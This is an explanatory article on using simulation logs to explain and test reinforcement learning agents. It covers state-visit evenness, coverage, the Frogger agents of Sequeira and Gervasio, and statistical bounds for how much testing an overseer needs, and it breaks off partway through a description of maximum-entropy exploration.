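# Explaining a Reinforcement Learning Agent's Behaviour from Its Simulation Logs

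## What is being explained, and from what records?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number that scores the result. Over many attempts, the agent shifts towards choices that bring a higher total score. Agents trained this way have outplayed people at Go, chess and poker.

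A trained agent chooses actions without explaining them. The overseer, the person who must judge the agent and decide whether to deploy it, retrain it or take over from it, therefore needs another way to learn about it. One option is to run the agent in simulation, record the situations it encounters and the actions it takes, and compute statistics from the record. This work is part of explainable reinforcement learning, a young field. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, reviewed 189 studies and noted that few existed before 2017.

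### States, actions, rewards and values

The usual mathematical model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in a state s. The agent takes an action a, the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward R(s, a). "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, regardless of what happened earlier.

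The agent often receives only part of the state, called the observation, and two different states can produce the same observation. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one game. The sequence of states, actions and rewards in an episode is a trajectory, which some papers call a "trace". The log consists of all recorded trajectories, along with any internal quantities saved at each step.

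The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing an action in each state. It may specify a single action or give each action a probability. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards in a trajectory, where each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay.

Most algorithms get there by way of a value function, an estimate of the future reward to be had. V(s) is the estimate for a state. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the estimate for taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Under the best possible policy the Q-values satisfy

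Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, b),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over the actions b available there. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best continuation, averaged over the places where the agent may land. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, starts without knowing P or R. It tries actions, collects samples of the form (s, a, r, s′), and adjusts its Q-values step by step until they roughly agree with the equation.

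The discounted sum also obscures the reasons for an action. Suppose a game awards 5,000 points for reaching a goal ten moves away and deducts 1 point for every other move. With γ = 0.95, the first move towards the goal has a Q-value of about 3,140, although its own reward is −1. The agent can use this value to rank the move above the alternatives, but the value doesn't identify the goal, the route or the dangers along it.

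### What an overseer wants to know

A high return in training does not show that an agent is fit for use. Bekkemoen explains that the agent learns to maximise its return, but the consequences of an error after deployment are often hard or impossible to write into the rewards. Conditions may also change, and nobody can audit every possible situation. The overseer therefore wants to know what the agent will do, where it is weak and whether it is ready. An average return does little to help find a fault, let alone fix it.

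Bekkemoen lists six kinds of question that people ask about reinforcement learning agents: how the agent works, what it did or will do, why it took some action, why it did not take another, what it would do if something happened, and how to get it to act differently. Of these, a reader can learn only what the agent did directly from a log. The log helps predict what the agent will do only to the extent that future situations resemble the recorded ones. For the "why" questions, it contains at most the values the agent used to rank its options.

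Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts the field differently, by what a method tries to explain: the whole policy, a particular sequence of events, or a single action. Statistics over a log mainly describe the policy, though they can also point to a sequence or an action worth examining. They may not be explanations at all. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) present the most fully developed example of the approach in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. They say in a footnote that their framework's outputs are material from which a person can interpret the agent's behaviour, not explanations.

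### A running example: Frogger

To test their framework on agents whose faults they already knew, Sequeira and Gervasio built three agents for the video game Frogger. The player moves frogs, one at a time, from a grass strip at the bottom of the screen to lilypads at the top. Each frog has to cross a road full of cars, then another strip of grass, then a river, by jumping on logs. Each action moves the frog 40 pixels north, south, east or west, and there is no action for standing still. Getting two frogs onto lilypads completes a level, after which the cars and logs speed up. The player has three lives and 100 moves per level, and loses a life when a car hits the frog, when the frog jumps into the water or rides a log off the screen, or when the moves run out.

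The agents receive very little of this. They observe one feature for each of four directions, and each feature takes one of six values: empty, water, car, log, lilypad or bounds (the edge of the playing area). There are therefore at most 6⁴ = 1,296 different observations. The value "empty" covers both road and grass, and "car" doesn't indicate the car's type or distance. The "log" feature is based on a prediction of how nearby logs will move, but the prediction is imperfect because the agent has no access to their speeds, and a jump towards a log can still end in the river.

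A frog that arrives on a lilypad earns 5,000 points. Each death costs 200, the loss of the last life costs 300, and every time step costs 1. The three agents differ from one another in a few settings:

- The optimized agent sees cars at a moderate distance. Sequeira and Gervasio tuned its parameters by experiment until it played very well.
- The high-vision agent sees cars from much further away. It stands for a machine with badly calibrated sensors.
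- The fear-water agent has the eyesight of the optimized agent, but a death in the river costs it 10,000 points instead of 200. It stands for a machine whose designer chose the wrong rewards.

Sequeira and Gervasio trained each agent by Q-learning for 2,000 episodes, then tested it for another 2,000. An episode was one game, which ended when the agent lost its third life or after 300 time steps. The table gives the settings and test results.

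| | Optimized | High-vision | Fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range for seeing cars to the side (pixels) | 60 | 140 | 60 |
| Range for seeing cars ahead and behind (pixels) | 40 | 120 | 40 |
| Reward for a death in the river | −200 | −200 | −10,000 |
| Q-values at the start of training | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Mean level reached | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Deaths in the river | 2,395 | 411 | 0 |
| Deaths by car | 1,051 | 888 | 3,604 |
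| Lives lost to the move limit | 14 | 3,027 | 2,396 |
| All lives lost | 3,460 | 4,326 | 6,000 |
| Mean time steps per episode | 288 | 291 | 222 |

The high-vision agent played worse even though it could see farther. It crosses the road cautiously and cars hit it less often, but it wastes moves, and 70% of its lost lives are due to the move limit. This is probably because its observations don't include distance. A car three moves away and a car right beside the frog give the same observation, so an agent with a long range detects danger nearly everywhere.

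The fear-water agent lost all three lives in each of its 2,000 games and never got past the first level. It can cross the road but does not jump onto the logs, so it eventually gets hit by a car or runs out of moves. Sequeira and Gervasio attribute this mainly to the penalty for drowning, but they also gave this agent different initial Q-values. The other two agents started training with every Q-value at 5,000, as if each untried action were as good as reaching a lilypad. This encourages an agent to try every action until experience lowers the estimates. The fear-water agent started at zero, so it had much less incentive to explore. We cannot tell from its test results alone how much of the failure comes from the penalty and how much from the initial Q-values.

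In the river row, the optimized agent has the most deaths of the three, 2,395, and the fear-water agent has none. The optimized agent drowns often because it reaches the river often, so these counts alone don't measure how safe each agent is near water. Comparing agents by their failures also requires a count of the occasions on which each could have failed.

### What the log holds

The framework therefore starts with three counts: n(s), the number of times the agent encountered s; n(s, a), the number of times it then took action a; and n(s, a, s′), the number of times this led to s′. When the agent sees only part of the state, as in Frogger, s stands for an observation, and situations that look alike to the agent share one count.

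Dividing the counts gives estimated probabilities. Suppose an agent receives a particular observation, with a log to the north, 200 times. It jumps north 160 times, landing on the log 152 times and in the water 8 times. The estimated probability that a jump succeeds is n(s, a, s′)/n(s, a) = 152/160 = 0.95, which describes the game as this agent encounters it. The agent's own behaviour is described by the estimated probability that it jumps north, n(s, a)/n(s) = 160/200 = 0.80.

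The reward estimate is a running average. If a landing brings −1 and a drowning −201 (the penalty plus the −1 for the time step), the average for the jump is (152 × −1 + 8 × −201)/160 = −11. On immediate reward alone, the jump looks bad. Only the Q-values reflect its worth. The log copies them from the learning algorithm, along with V(s), the highest Q-value in the state.

Sequeira and Gervasio add two further records in an appendix. One is the last time step at which the agent met a given situation, which makes it possible to find situations that it has not seen for a long while. The other is the prediction error, the gap between what a Q-value promised and what one step of experience delivered:

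r + γ · max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a).

An error well above zero means the outcome was better than estimated, and one well below zero means it was worse. The simulation log records the average error for each state-action pair. Suppose the jump has a Q-value of 3,000, γ is 0.95, and the best next Q-value is 3,300 after a landing and 700 after a drowning, which returns the agent to the start. A landing then gives an error of +134 and a drowning gives −2,536. Over 95 landings and 5 drownings, the average is about 0.5. A small average signed error therefore shows that the estimate is right on the whole, but the next jump could still end in a drowning.

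An overseer can collect the counts by watching the agent, provided that the simulator outputs what the agent observes. Q-values, V and the prediction errors have to come from inside the agent, and only part of the analysis is possible with algorithms that do not produce all of them. Counting also requires situations to recur, as they do in Frogger, which has only a handful of features. Situations hardly ever recur for a neural network that takes in camera images. The same research group later built a toolkit, *IxDRL* (2023), for policies of that kind.

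### Three levels of analysis

A log of thousands of episodes is too long for a person to read, so an analysis has to select the parts worth reading. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning through Introspection*, Sequeira, Yeh and Gervasio (2019) proposed doing this at three levels. They use "interestingness element", a term from data mining, for anything an analysis selects, whether a state, a sequence or a summary statistic.

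The lowest level of analysis concerns the task. It uses the estimated transitions and rewards to find actions whose outcomes are hard to predict and situations with unusually high or low rewards. The next level concerns the agent's behaviour and history in its interaction with the task: which situations it met often, rarely or not recently, where it spread its choices over many actions and where it consistently chose one, what it values highly, and where its predictions were wrong. The top level, which Sequeira and colleagues call a meta-analysis, combines results from the other two. For example, it can use the possible transitions between states and the value the agent gives each state to find states that the agent values at least as highly as every state that can follow them. Such states work as goals. If the designer supplies a list of intended goals, the analysis can flag any that the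 agent has acquired on its own.

The levels are less separate in the data than the division suggests. Even the lowest level describes the task only as this agent encountered it, because every estimate comes from the agent's own visits. Sequeira and Gervasio acknowledge that the reward estimate may miss parts of the true reward function for this reason. For example, if the agent never reaches a lilypad, its log contains no reward for reaching one.

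*Interactive Explanations* (2021), from a different group, implements all three levels of the scheme and adds "why" and "why not" questions, which are answered by comparing the chosen action with the alternatives. Users can also see how safe an action is in a given state and correct that figure by hand.

### Training runs or test runs

All these figures depend on which episodes were logged. Sequeira and Gervasio let the user log training episodes, test episodes or both. For Frogger, they logged both, 4,000 episodes per agent, because they wanted to capture the challenges of learning as well as the finished policy.

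The training episodes are worth keeping because a trained agent avoids the situations that once hurt it, so they drop out of its later record. The fear-water agent's test episodes contain no drowning, and the experience that taught it to stay out of the river is only in the training log. Behaviour also tends to vary less in test runs. While learning, the Frogger agents chose actions partly at random. A "temperature" controlled how random the choices were, and it fell from about 20 at the start to about 0.18 after 1,000 episodes. In the tests it was 0.05, where an agent practically always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the log shows nearly the same action every time a situation recurs. Any measure of how widely the agent spreads its choices, such as the evenness (a form of entropy) that the framework uses, would then be close to zero almost everywhere and could not distinguish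 hard decisions from easy ones.

A training log records the behaviour of many policies, most of which the agent has since discarded. Averaged over 100 repetitions of the training, the optimized agent began to reach lilypads only around episode 1,250, about five eighths of the way through. Nearly a third of a combined log of 4,000 training and testing episodes therefore comes from an agent that had not yet learned to reach them. If an agent met an observation 300 times in training and went north 120 times, then met it 100 times in testing and went north every time, the combined log would give a probability of 220/400 = 0.55 for going north. For the policy that the overseer is about to deploy, the probability is close to 1.

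Sequeira and Gervasio defend the combined figure by arguing that it retains traces of what was hard to learn. That is a fair argument if the question is where the agent had trouble. But 0.55 is wrong as a prediction of what the agent will do, and they note that one could use the learned policy directly instead.

Mixing episodes from different stages of training distorts transition estimates less, because the rules of the game stay the same while the agent learns, and more episodes provide more samples. But if the agent sees only part of the game, what follows "car to the north" depends on the lanes in which it usually sees a car there, and those lanes change with the policy.

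Sequeira and Gervasio took the video clips they showed to people only from test episodes, so that viewers would not mistake an exploratory blunder for a limitation of the agent. Exploration can also make statistics misleading, and keeping separate counts for training and testing takes little work. If an agent's choices in some state varied widely in training but hardly at all in testing, the state was probably difficult to learn and the policy has since settled on a choice, which may be wrong. Combined counts would show only moderate uncertainty in that state.

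## How evenly did the agent visit the states?

Dividing n(s), the number of visits to a state, by the number of time steps in the log gives p(s), the share of its time the agent spent in that state. These shares make up the state distribution. Each Frogger agent met well over a hundred different observations, too many for an overseer to take in at a glance, so Sequeira and Gervasio condense the distribution into two figures. Dispersion measures how equally the agent divided its time among the states, and coverage is the proportion of states it visited at least once.

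### Evenness and its N

The measure of dispersion is evenness, which comes from ecology and also goes by the name of Pielou's index. An ecologist who has counted the plants in a meadow may want to know whether a few species dominate it. With states in place of species and time steps in place of plants, the same formula works for an agent. It starts from the entropy of the distribution:

H = −Σ p(s) ln p(s)

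The entropy is 0 if the agent spends all its time in one state. It is highest if the agent spends an equal share, 1/N, in each of N states. Each state then contributes (1/N) ln N, and the N contributions add up to ln N. Dividing H by this maximum gives a number between 0 and 1:

evenness = −Σ p(s) ln p(s) / ln N

Suppose an agent spends 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent of its time in four states. The four entropy terms are 0.347, 0.361, 0.285 and 0.150, so H is about 1.14. If N counts only the four states that the agent visited, the evenness is 1.14/ln 4 = 0.82. If the task has ten possible states and N counts them all, the evenness is 1.14/ln 10 = 0.50. The second value is lower because the six unvisited states raise the maximum entropy without adding to H.

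Both figures are correct, but the first measures only how evenly the agent divided its time among the states it visited, while the second is also lowered by the states it never reached. Any report of evenness therefore has to include N. This also holds when the framework applies the formula to the states that follow an action and to the agent's choice of actions.

### The effective number of states

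Converting the entropy into a number of states avoids the need to choose N. An agent that divides its time equally among k states has an entropy of ln k, so exp(H) equals k. For the agent above, exp(1.14) is 3.13, so its visits are about as spread out as those of an agent that divides its time equally among three states. This "effective number of states" is the same whether the task has four possible states or ten.

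Some software uses "evenness" for a different ratio. The package immuneML, which analyses collections of immune receptors, divides the effective number by the number of distinct items, without taking logarithms. In the four-state example that gives 3.13/4 = 0.78 instead of 0.82. Its formula also has a parameter, α, that sets how much weight the common items receive. The value 0.78 is the limit as α approaches 1, and with α = 2 the same visits give 0.68. Evenness figures from different programs may therefore not be comparable even if N is the same.

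### Coverage

Coverage ignores how often the agent visited a state, as long as it did so at least once:

coverage = (number of states with n(s) > 0) / (number of states in the defined set)

The agent in the example visited four of ten states, so its coverage is 0.4. An agent that spent 97 per cent of its time in one state and 1 per cent in each of three others would also have a coverage of 0.4, but its evenness over the ten states would be only 0.07. This second agent would have had real practice in hardly more than one state, compared with at least three for the first. The overseer sets a target in advance for how much coverage is enough.

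Coverage also depends on the length of the log. If a state has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing at each time step, and the steps are independent, a log of 1,000 steps will miss it about nine times in ten. A log of 100,000 steps will almost certainly contain it. Coverage can therefore rise just because the simulation ran longer, even if the policy is the same. Evenness with a fixed N changes much less, because a state with only a few visits adds very little to the entropy.

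Sequeira and Gervasio describe coverage as how much of the observation space the agent observed, but their printed formula gives the average number of visits per observation. It adds up n(z), the number of visits to observation z, over all observations and divides by the number of possible observations. For the optimized agent, the test episodes alone contain about 576,000 time steps, which is an average of 444 visits for each of the 1,296 observations. This cannot be a proportion, and they report a coverage of 0.09 for this agent, so the formula probably contains a notation error and their program computed something else.

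### The Frogger figures

The table gives the paper's results for the three agents, with training and test episodes combined. The row for coverage out of 1,296 is recalculated from the paper's counts.

| | Optimized | High-vision | Fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenness | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Different observations met | 348 | 390 | 194 |
| Coverage in the article | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Coverage out of 1,296 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
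| Observations with at least 15,000 visits | 18 | 19 | 14 |
| Observations with at most 150 visits | 8 | 20 | 35 |
| Observations not met since the first 40% of the log | 2 | 6 | 16 |

The coverage figures in the article do not fit its description of the game. The features allow 1,296 combinations, so 348 observations would be 27 per cent of the total, but the article reports 9 per cent. No single larger total, N, would explain the figures for all three agents. To match the reported coverage after rounding, N would have to be between 3,663 and 4,094 for the agent with 348 observations, between 4,105 and 4,588 for the high-vision agent with 390, and between 2,985 and 3,527 for the fear-water agent with 194.

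The evenness figures also cannot have been calculated with an N of 3,663 or more. The maximum evenness for an agent that visited 348 states is ln 348/ln N, which would then be about 0.71 or less, below the reported 0.78.

The fear-water agent's visits also rule out N = 1,296. An evenness of 0.73 would then require an effective number of at least 181 observations out of the 194 it met, so it would have had to visit them almost equally. But 35 of the 194 occurred 150 times or fewer. Together they make up at most 5,250 visits in a log of more than 440,000 time steps, so the agent spent nearly all of its time on the other 159. Even if it had divided that time equally, its effective number would have been only about 167.

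The most natural remaining candidate is the number of observations each agent met. It fits every evenness figure in the table, but so do other values, and the article's numbers are not enough to determine which one the program used. The raw counts of 348, 390 and 194 are safer to work with than the percentages.

If N is the number of observations met, the effective numbers are about 96 for the optimized agent, 105 for the high-vision agent and 47 for the fear-water agent. The fear-water agent's effective number is then about half the optimized agent's, although their evenness differs by only 0.05. Dividing by the maximum to get evenness removes most of the difference, because the maximum is smaller for an agent that meets fewer observations.

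The optimized agent's visits may also be less equal than an evenness of 0.78 suggests. It met 18 observations, 5 per cent of all those it met, at least 15,000 times each. Its log has at most about 1,176,000 steps, so it spent at least 23 per cent of its time in those 18 observations.

Sequeira and Gervasio connect the first two agents' wider coverage and greater dispersion with their better play. That is plausible for the fear-water agent, which stays off the logs and so misses many of the observations available on the river. The connection does not hold between the other two agents. The high-vision agent visited states as evenly as the optimized agent and met 42 more observations, yet it played much worse. Its longer range of sight probably explains the extra observations. An agent that detects cars from far away will more often detect them in two or three directions at once, so it registers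 combinations that the optimized agent would not register from the same spot.

### What a high or low figure can mean

Three invented agents each start in one corner of an empty 10-by-10 grid and have to reach the opposite corner by moving between adjacent cells. The first always takes the same shortest route, which passes through 19 cells. The second wanders over the whole grid and spends equal time in every cell. The third moves back and forth between two cells because it has learned to avoid all the others.

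| | Cells visited | Coverage | Evenness, N = cells visited | Evenness, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | 19 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Wandering | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shuttling | 2 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.15 |

When N is the number of cells visited, the evenness is 1 for all three agents, so it doesn't distinguish them. With N = 100 it does, but the aimless agent scores highest and the efficient one scores in the middle. High evenness could also come from an agent that handles tasks all over the grid, if its starting points and goals varied, and low evenness could come from an agent that has found the best route or one that avoids leaving the corner.

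The overseer can use the return to distinguish some of these cases, since the agent on the shortest route collects its reward and the shuttling agent does not. But the return doesn't show how well the efficient agent would perform off its route. In the grid, that agent's log covers only 19 of the 100 cells, and a high return on those is no evidence of how it would perform on the other 81.

States that cannot occur also lower both figures when N includes them. Frogger's lilypads are at the top of the screen, so a frog never has one to its south. That alone rules out 216 of the 1,296 combinations, leaving 1,080. A frog also cannot have a car to its north and water to its south, because the road is below the river. Sequeira and Gervasio mention physically impossible situations and how much the agent explored among the explanations for unbalanced visits.

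*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison* (Lee, 2022) divides states into on-policy, off-policy and unreachable. An agent meets on-policy states when it follows its own policy. Off-policy states are possible in the task, but this agent doesn't get to them. Unreachable states cannot occur in play. The off-policy states are the gap in coverage that matters to an overseer, and the unreachable ones should be excluded from N. In Frogger, someone who knows the game can list many of the unreachable states by hand, but in a larger task it may be impossible to tell whether an unvisited state is unreachable or merely avoided.

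### The choice of features and bins

Evenness also depends on how the analyst divides the world into states, even when the agent's behaviour is the same. In the earlier example, where the visits were split 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent, merging the two least visited states gives shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent and raises the evenness over visited states from 0.82 to 0.94. Merging the two most visited states instead gives shares of 80, 15 and 5 per cent and lowers the evenness to 0.56.

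Adding a feature can have a similar effect. Suppose the simulator switches between day and night independently of everything else and spends half the time in each. Recording the time of day as a feature turns four visited states into eight, doubles the effective number from 3.13 to 6.27 and raises the evenness to 0.88. The agent's behaviour has not become more varied, and its policy may not depend on whether it is day or night.

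The same problem arises with continuous quantities, such as a car's speed, which the analyst has to divide into bins so that states can recur. Wide bins make coverage easy to achieve but can hide dangerous differences within a bin. Narrow bins produce many states that the agent visits once or never. Frogger's features are already coarse enough that a frog in a gap between cars can share an observation with a frog safe on the grass. To compare agents, an overseer can repeat the calculation with two or three sets of bins and check whether the agents' ranking depends on the bins.

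### Frequent, rare and long-unvisited states

The single-number measures don't show which states the agent favoured, so the framework also lists frequent observations, with at least 15,000 visits each, and infrequent ones, with at most 150. Over 4,000 episodes, 150 visits is about one every 27 episodes.

The optimized agent's frequent observations are of cars or empty space on the road and logs on the river. The high-vision agent's frequent observations come from the road and involve cars, while the fear-water agent's come from the road and the middle strip of grass. The optimized and high-vision agents therefore differ in what they frequently observe, although the evenness of their visits did not distinguish them.

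Rare observations also depend on the agent's habits. The high-vision agent's rare observations occur on logs near the left border. According to Sequeira and Gervasio, this agent avoids the left side of the road and so tends to reach the river on the right. A state may therefore be rare because of a choice the agent made much earlier. For the fear-water agent, 35 of 194 observations (18 per cent) are infrequent, compared with 2 per cent for the optimized agent. Sequeira and Gervasio attribute the higher share to how quickly the fear-water agent learned to avoid the logs.

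Fixed thresholds on visit counts don't account for differences in log length. The fear-water agent's test games were on average 23 per cent shorter than the optimized agent's, so a state that took up the same share of both agents' time had correspondingly fewer visits from the fear-water agent. A threshold on the share p(s) would avoid this.

A low visit count can mean that a state seldom arises or that the agent has learned to avoid it, and the time of the last visit helps to distinguish the two. The framework marks an observation as "ancient" if the agent last met it in the first 40 per cent of the log. If training and test games are about equally long, that cut-off falls within training, so an ancient observation never came up in a test. The optimized agent has 2 ancient observations and the fear-water agent has 16. An observation with 4,000 visits, all early in training, would suggest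 that the agent used to go there and stopped, while one with 40 visits spread over the whole log is more likely just uncommon. The first kind deserves a closer look because the agent may have stopped visiting a place that it needs to pass through.

Whole observations can also be rare even when parts of them are common. The framework therefore looks for features that tend to appear together. It uses the Jaccard index, which for two features is the number of time steps with both divided by the number with at least one. If a car is to the north in 300 steps, a car is to the south in 250, and both are there in 160, the index is 160/390 = 0.41. With a threshold of 0.4, the analysis found five such sets of features for the optimized agent, six for the high-vision agent and four for the fear-water agent. Combinations that rarely appear are also useful because they can point to limits of the agent's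 perception or to states that are impossible in the game.

### Comparing agents by where they spend their time

Two agents can have the same evenness and coverage but divide their time among the states very differently. If one spends 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent of its time in four states and another spends 5, 15, 30 and 50 per cent in the same four, every summary figure so far is identical. Comparing them state by state gives differences of 45, 15, 15 and 45 percentage points. Half their sum is 60, so the first agent would have to move 60 per cent of its time to other states to match the second.

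Comparing how evenly two agents visited the states works only if each state means the same thing for both. In Frogger it does not, because the high-vision agent registers a "car to the east" from much further away than the optimized agent does. Sequeira and Gervasio also compared the share of game time each agent spent in four regions of the screen: the river, the middle grass, the road and the bottom strip. These regions are the same for every agent, whatever it sees. The high-vision agent spent more time on the road than the optimized one, which explains its lost lives much better than how evenly it visited the states.

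Lee compares the agent with a baseline policy at particular states, because a difference in occupancy alone does not show which agent does better or where their behaviour diverged. Both runs follow the agent's policy up to a chosen state, then one continues with it and the other switches to the baseline. Lee counts how often each run visits every state from then on, and multiplies these occupancy frequencies by the states' rewards to calculate the reward that follows. The important states are those where switching changes the accumulated reward the most.

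The counts show where a difference in expected reward comes from. In an invented example, reaching the goal earns 10 points, falling into a pit loses 10, and crossing an ordinary cell loses 1. After the chosen state, the agent reaches the goal in 90 per cent of runs, falls into the pit in 10 per cent and crosses 6 ordinary cells on average. Ignoring discounting, its expected reward is 9 − 1 − 6 = 2. The baseline reaches the goal in 60 per cent of runs, never falls into the pit and crosses 9 ordinary cells on average, so its expected reward is 6 − 0 − 9 = −3. The agent is ahead by 5 points because it gains 3 by reaching the goal more often and 3 by crossing fewer cells, but loses 1 by falling into the pit. An overseer who thinks a fall is worse than the 10-point penalty implies would want to know that the agent falls more often than the baseline.

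The method requires more than the agent's own log, since someone has to choose a baseline and work out what would happen after the switch. That choice also affects which states count as important, because a cautious baseline and a reckless one will differ from the agent in different states. Lee tested the approach on a grid world and on blackjack, which have few enough states to keep a separate frequency for each.

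For agents with far more states, *VISITOR* (Metz, Bykovets and colleagues, 2023) replaces the list of frequencies with a map. The software places similar states close together in two dimensions and draws each episode as a path between them. It computes the layout from all the recorded episodes, across agents and stages of training, so each region of the map means the same thing for all of them. An analyst can then see where two agents' paths run together and at which decision points they separate. The reinforcement learning experts whom the researchers interviewed beforehand mostly relied on overall performance figures and on watching the agent, often on video.

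Metz and colleagues also point out that someone testing a reinforcement learning agent can choose only the starting states, whereas every test image for an image classifier can be chosen. The agent's later states depend on its policy and on how the environment responds, which complicates every comparison of this kind. Two agents should therefore at least start from the same states, under the same settings. Even then, their later states will differ in difficulty. For example, the optimized agent reaches the faster levels of Frogger and the fear-water agent does not. Since speed is not among the features, visits to the same observation can come from a slow game for one agent and a fast game for the other. Comparing the agents level by level would remove that difference, but only for the levels that both reach.

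## How much must a simulation cover?

Most tasks have too many states for a simulation to visit them all. A coverage goal, set before the runs begin, specifies which states the simulation must reach and how often. Training and testing need separate goals, because in training the agent needs enough experience of a state to learn what to do there, while in testing the policy no longer changes and the overseer needs to see enough of what it does.

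A simulation log can meet one goal and miss the other. Because the fear-water agent avoids the river, its test games give the overseer little evidence of how it behaves on a floating log. A test can fill this gap by starting the frog on a floating log, where the agent would not have gone by itself.

Learning and testing also require different numbers of visits to a state. A learning algorithm usually needs many visits before its estimates settle. If the finished policy always takes the same action in that state, a single test visit reveals the action, but seeing the action's possible results may take many more. If a jump onto a log fails 5 per cent of the time, the overseer needs 59 jumps for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

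### What to count when full coverage is impossible

*Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) explains that training with Q-learning is guaranteed to converge only if the agent visits every state infinitely often, and that even random actions may not achieve this in a large state space. Many tests cannot visit every state even once. For example, ten features with ten values each make 10 billion states, and a simulator that runs 1,000 steps per second would need almost four months to visit them all, even if it never repeated a state.

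One remedy is to leave out unreachable states. A test still has to include any state that could occur after deployment, for example because of a sensor fault or a person handing over control halfway through a task, and that may still be a huge number of states.

Another remedy is to merge similar states into abstract states, as Frogger's observations do, and require the simulation to visit each one. A single visit then counts for all the states merged together, even if they differ in, for example, the speed of the cars.

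The overseer can also write a list of named situations. For Frogger, it might include a frog at the left border with cars on both sides, a log about to leave the screen, and a level with fewer than ten moves left. The list is short enough to check and easy to discuss with people who know the task, but it omits whatever nobody thought of. A more systematic list would include every pair of values from two different features at least once. The ten features above have 4,500 such pairs, and each state contains 45 of them, so a few hundred well-chosen states can include them all.

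### The chance of meeting something new

Coverage requires a known total number of states. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, does without one. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen:

chance of something new ≈ f₁/n,

where n is the number of independent observations and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

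Suppose an agent loses at least one life in every game, and the overseer sorts 1,000 games by what the agent observed just before its first death. The overseer finds 60 kinds of first death, 12 of which occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next game brings a new kind is 12/1,000, or 1.2 per cent, because if each game is removed from the log in turn, its kind of death is missing from the other 999 games in 12 of the 1,000 cases.

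An episode usually contains many states, so the overseer can use a variant of the estimate that divides the number of states seen in exactly one episode by the number of episodes. If 40 states each appeared in only one of 2,000 episodes, the estimate is that the next episode will add 0.02 new states on average, or about one every 50 episodes.

The estimate doesn't measure how harmful the unseen states are. With a 1 per cent chance of something new, the unseen states may all be harmless variations, or they may include the one situation in which the agent fails badly. The estimate also depends on how the overseer groups states into kinds, since coarser grouping leaves fewer kinds that occur only once. If every kind seen so far has occurred at least twice, the estimate is zero, although a new kind may still appear.

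### What zero failures can establish

The rule of three gives an upper limit for the probability of an event that has not happened yet. If an event has probability p in each episode, the chance that n independent episodes all pass without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln 0.05/n ≈ 3/n.

The fear-water agent did not drown in any of its 2,000 test episodes. The upper bound on its drowning rate is therefore 3/2,000, or 0.15 per cent per episode, so the record is still compatible with drownings in 15 of the next 10,000 episodes. The agent would have to play 300,000 episodes without drowning to lower the bound to 1 in 100,000.

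This bound applies only to the same policy under the same starting conditions, and every frog in the tests started on the bottom strip. Sequeira and Gervasio report that this agent's action choices on logs were very uncertain, so a frog that started on a log might drown far more often than 0.15 per cent of the time.

The bound can also apply to a particular situation, but then n is the number of episodes in which that situation occurred. If a frog had been on a log in only 10 of the 2,000 games and had never drowned, the rule would give an upper bound of 30 per cent on its chance of drowning in such games. The exact formula gives 26 per cent, because the rule is only a rough approximation when n is small.

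An overseer can use the same arithmetic to set a coverage goal. Showing that the agent fails at most 1 per cent of the time in a given situation takes about 300 failure-free episodes containing it. If the situation arises in one ordinary episode out of 100, the overseer needs about 30,000 ordinary episodes. Starting the simulation in the situation itself cuts this to about 300, provided the starts resemble how the situation arises in use.

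### Why to count episodes instead of time steps

The fear-water agent's 2,000 test games contain about 444,000 time steps. Consecutive steps are not independent, because they share the same game, the same traffic and often the same observation, so 444,000 is too large a value for n.

Suppose the 444,000 steps came from only ten very long games, and that one in ten starting conditions leads to an early drowning. Ten games would miss those conditions 35 per cent of the time. An overseer who then counted steps would get an upper bound of 3/444,000 per step, or 0.15 per cent for a game of 222 steps, when the true risk is 10 per cent. Counting the ten games instead gives an upper bound of 26 per cent, which is above the true risk.

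Counting steps distorts the Good-Turing estimate too. If an agent enters an unusual state in one episode and stays there for 30 steps, the state counts as seen 30 times instead of once, so the estimated chance of seeing a new state is too low.

The episodes also have to be independent. If the simulator and the policy are both deterministic and every run starts the same way, all 2,000 episodes will be identical. At the start of each game, Frogger avoids this by randomising the interval at which floating logs appear.

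### Exploring evenly during training

A common way to widen the agent's experience is to make it act at random in a small share of steps, and this share usually falls to zero over training. Other methods reward the agent for varying its actions. Both approaches affect the variety of states only indirectly, so an agent can vary its actions a lot and still be slow to reach new states. In a corridor of 100 cells, for example, an agent that steps left or right at random takes about 10,000 steps on average to get from one end to the other, while walking directly takes 99.

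Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, made an even state distribution the objective itself. Their agent receives no reward from the task. It builds up a collection of policies in rounds:

1. The algorithm estimates the share of time, p(s), that the current collection spends in each state.
2. It gives each state a temporary reward, which is higher the less time the collection spends there.
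3. It finds a policy that collects nearly as much of this reward as possible.
4. It adds that policy to the collection with a small weight. At the start of each run, the agent picks one policy at random according to the weights and follows it throughout.

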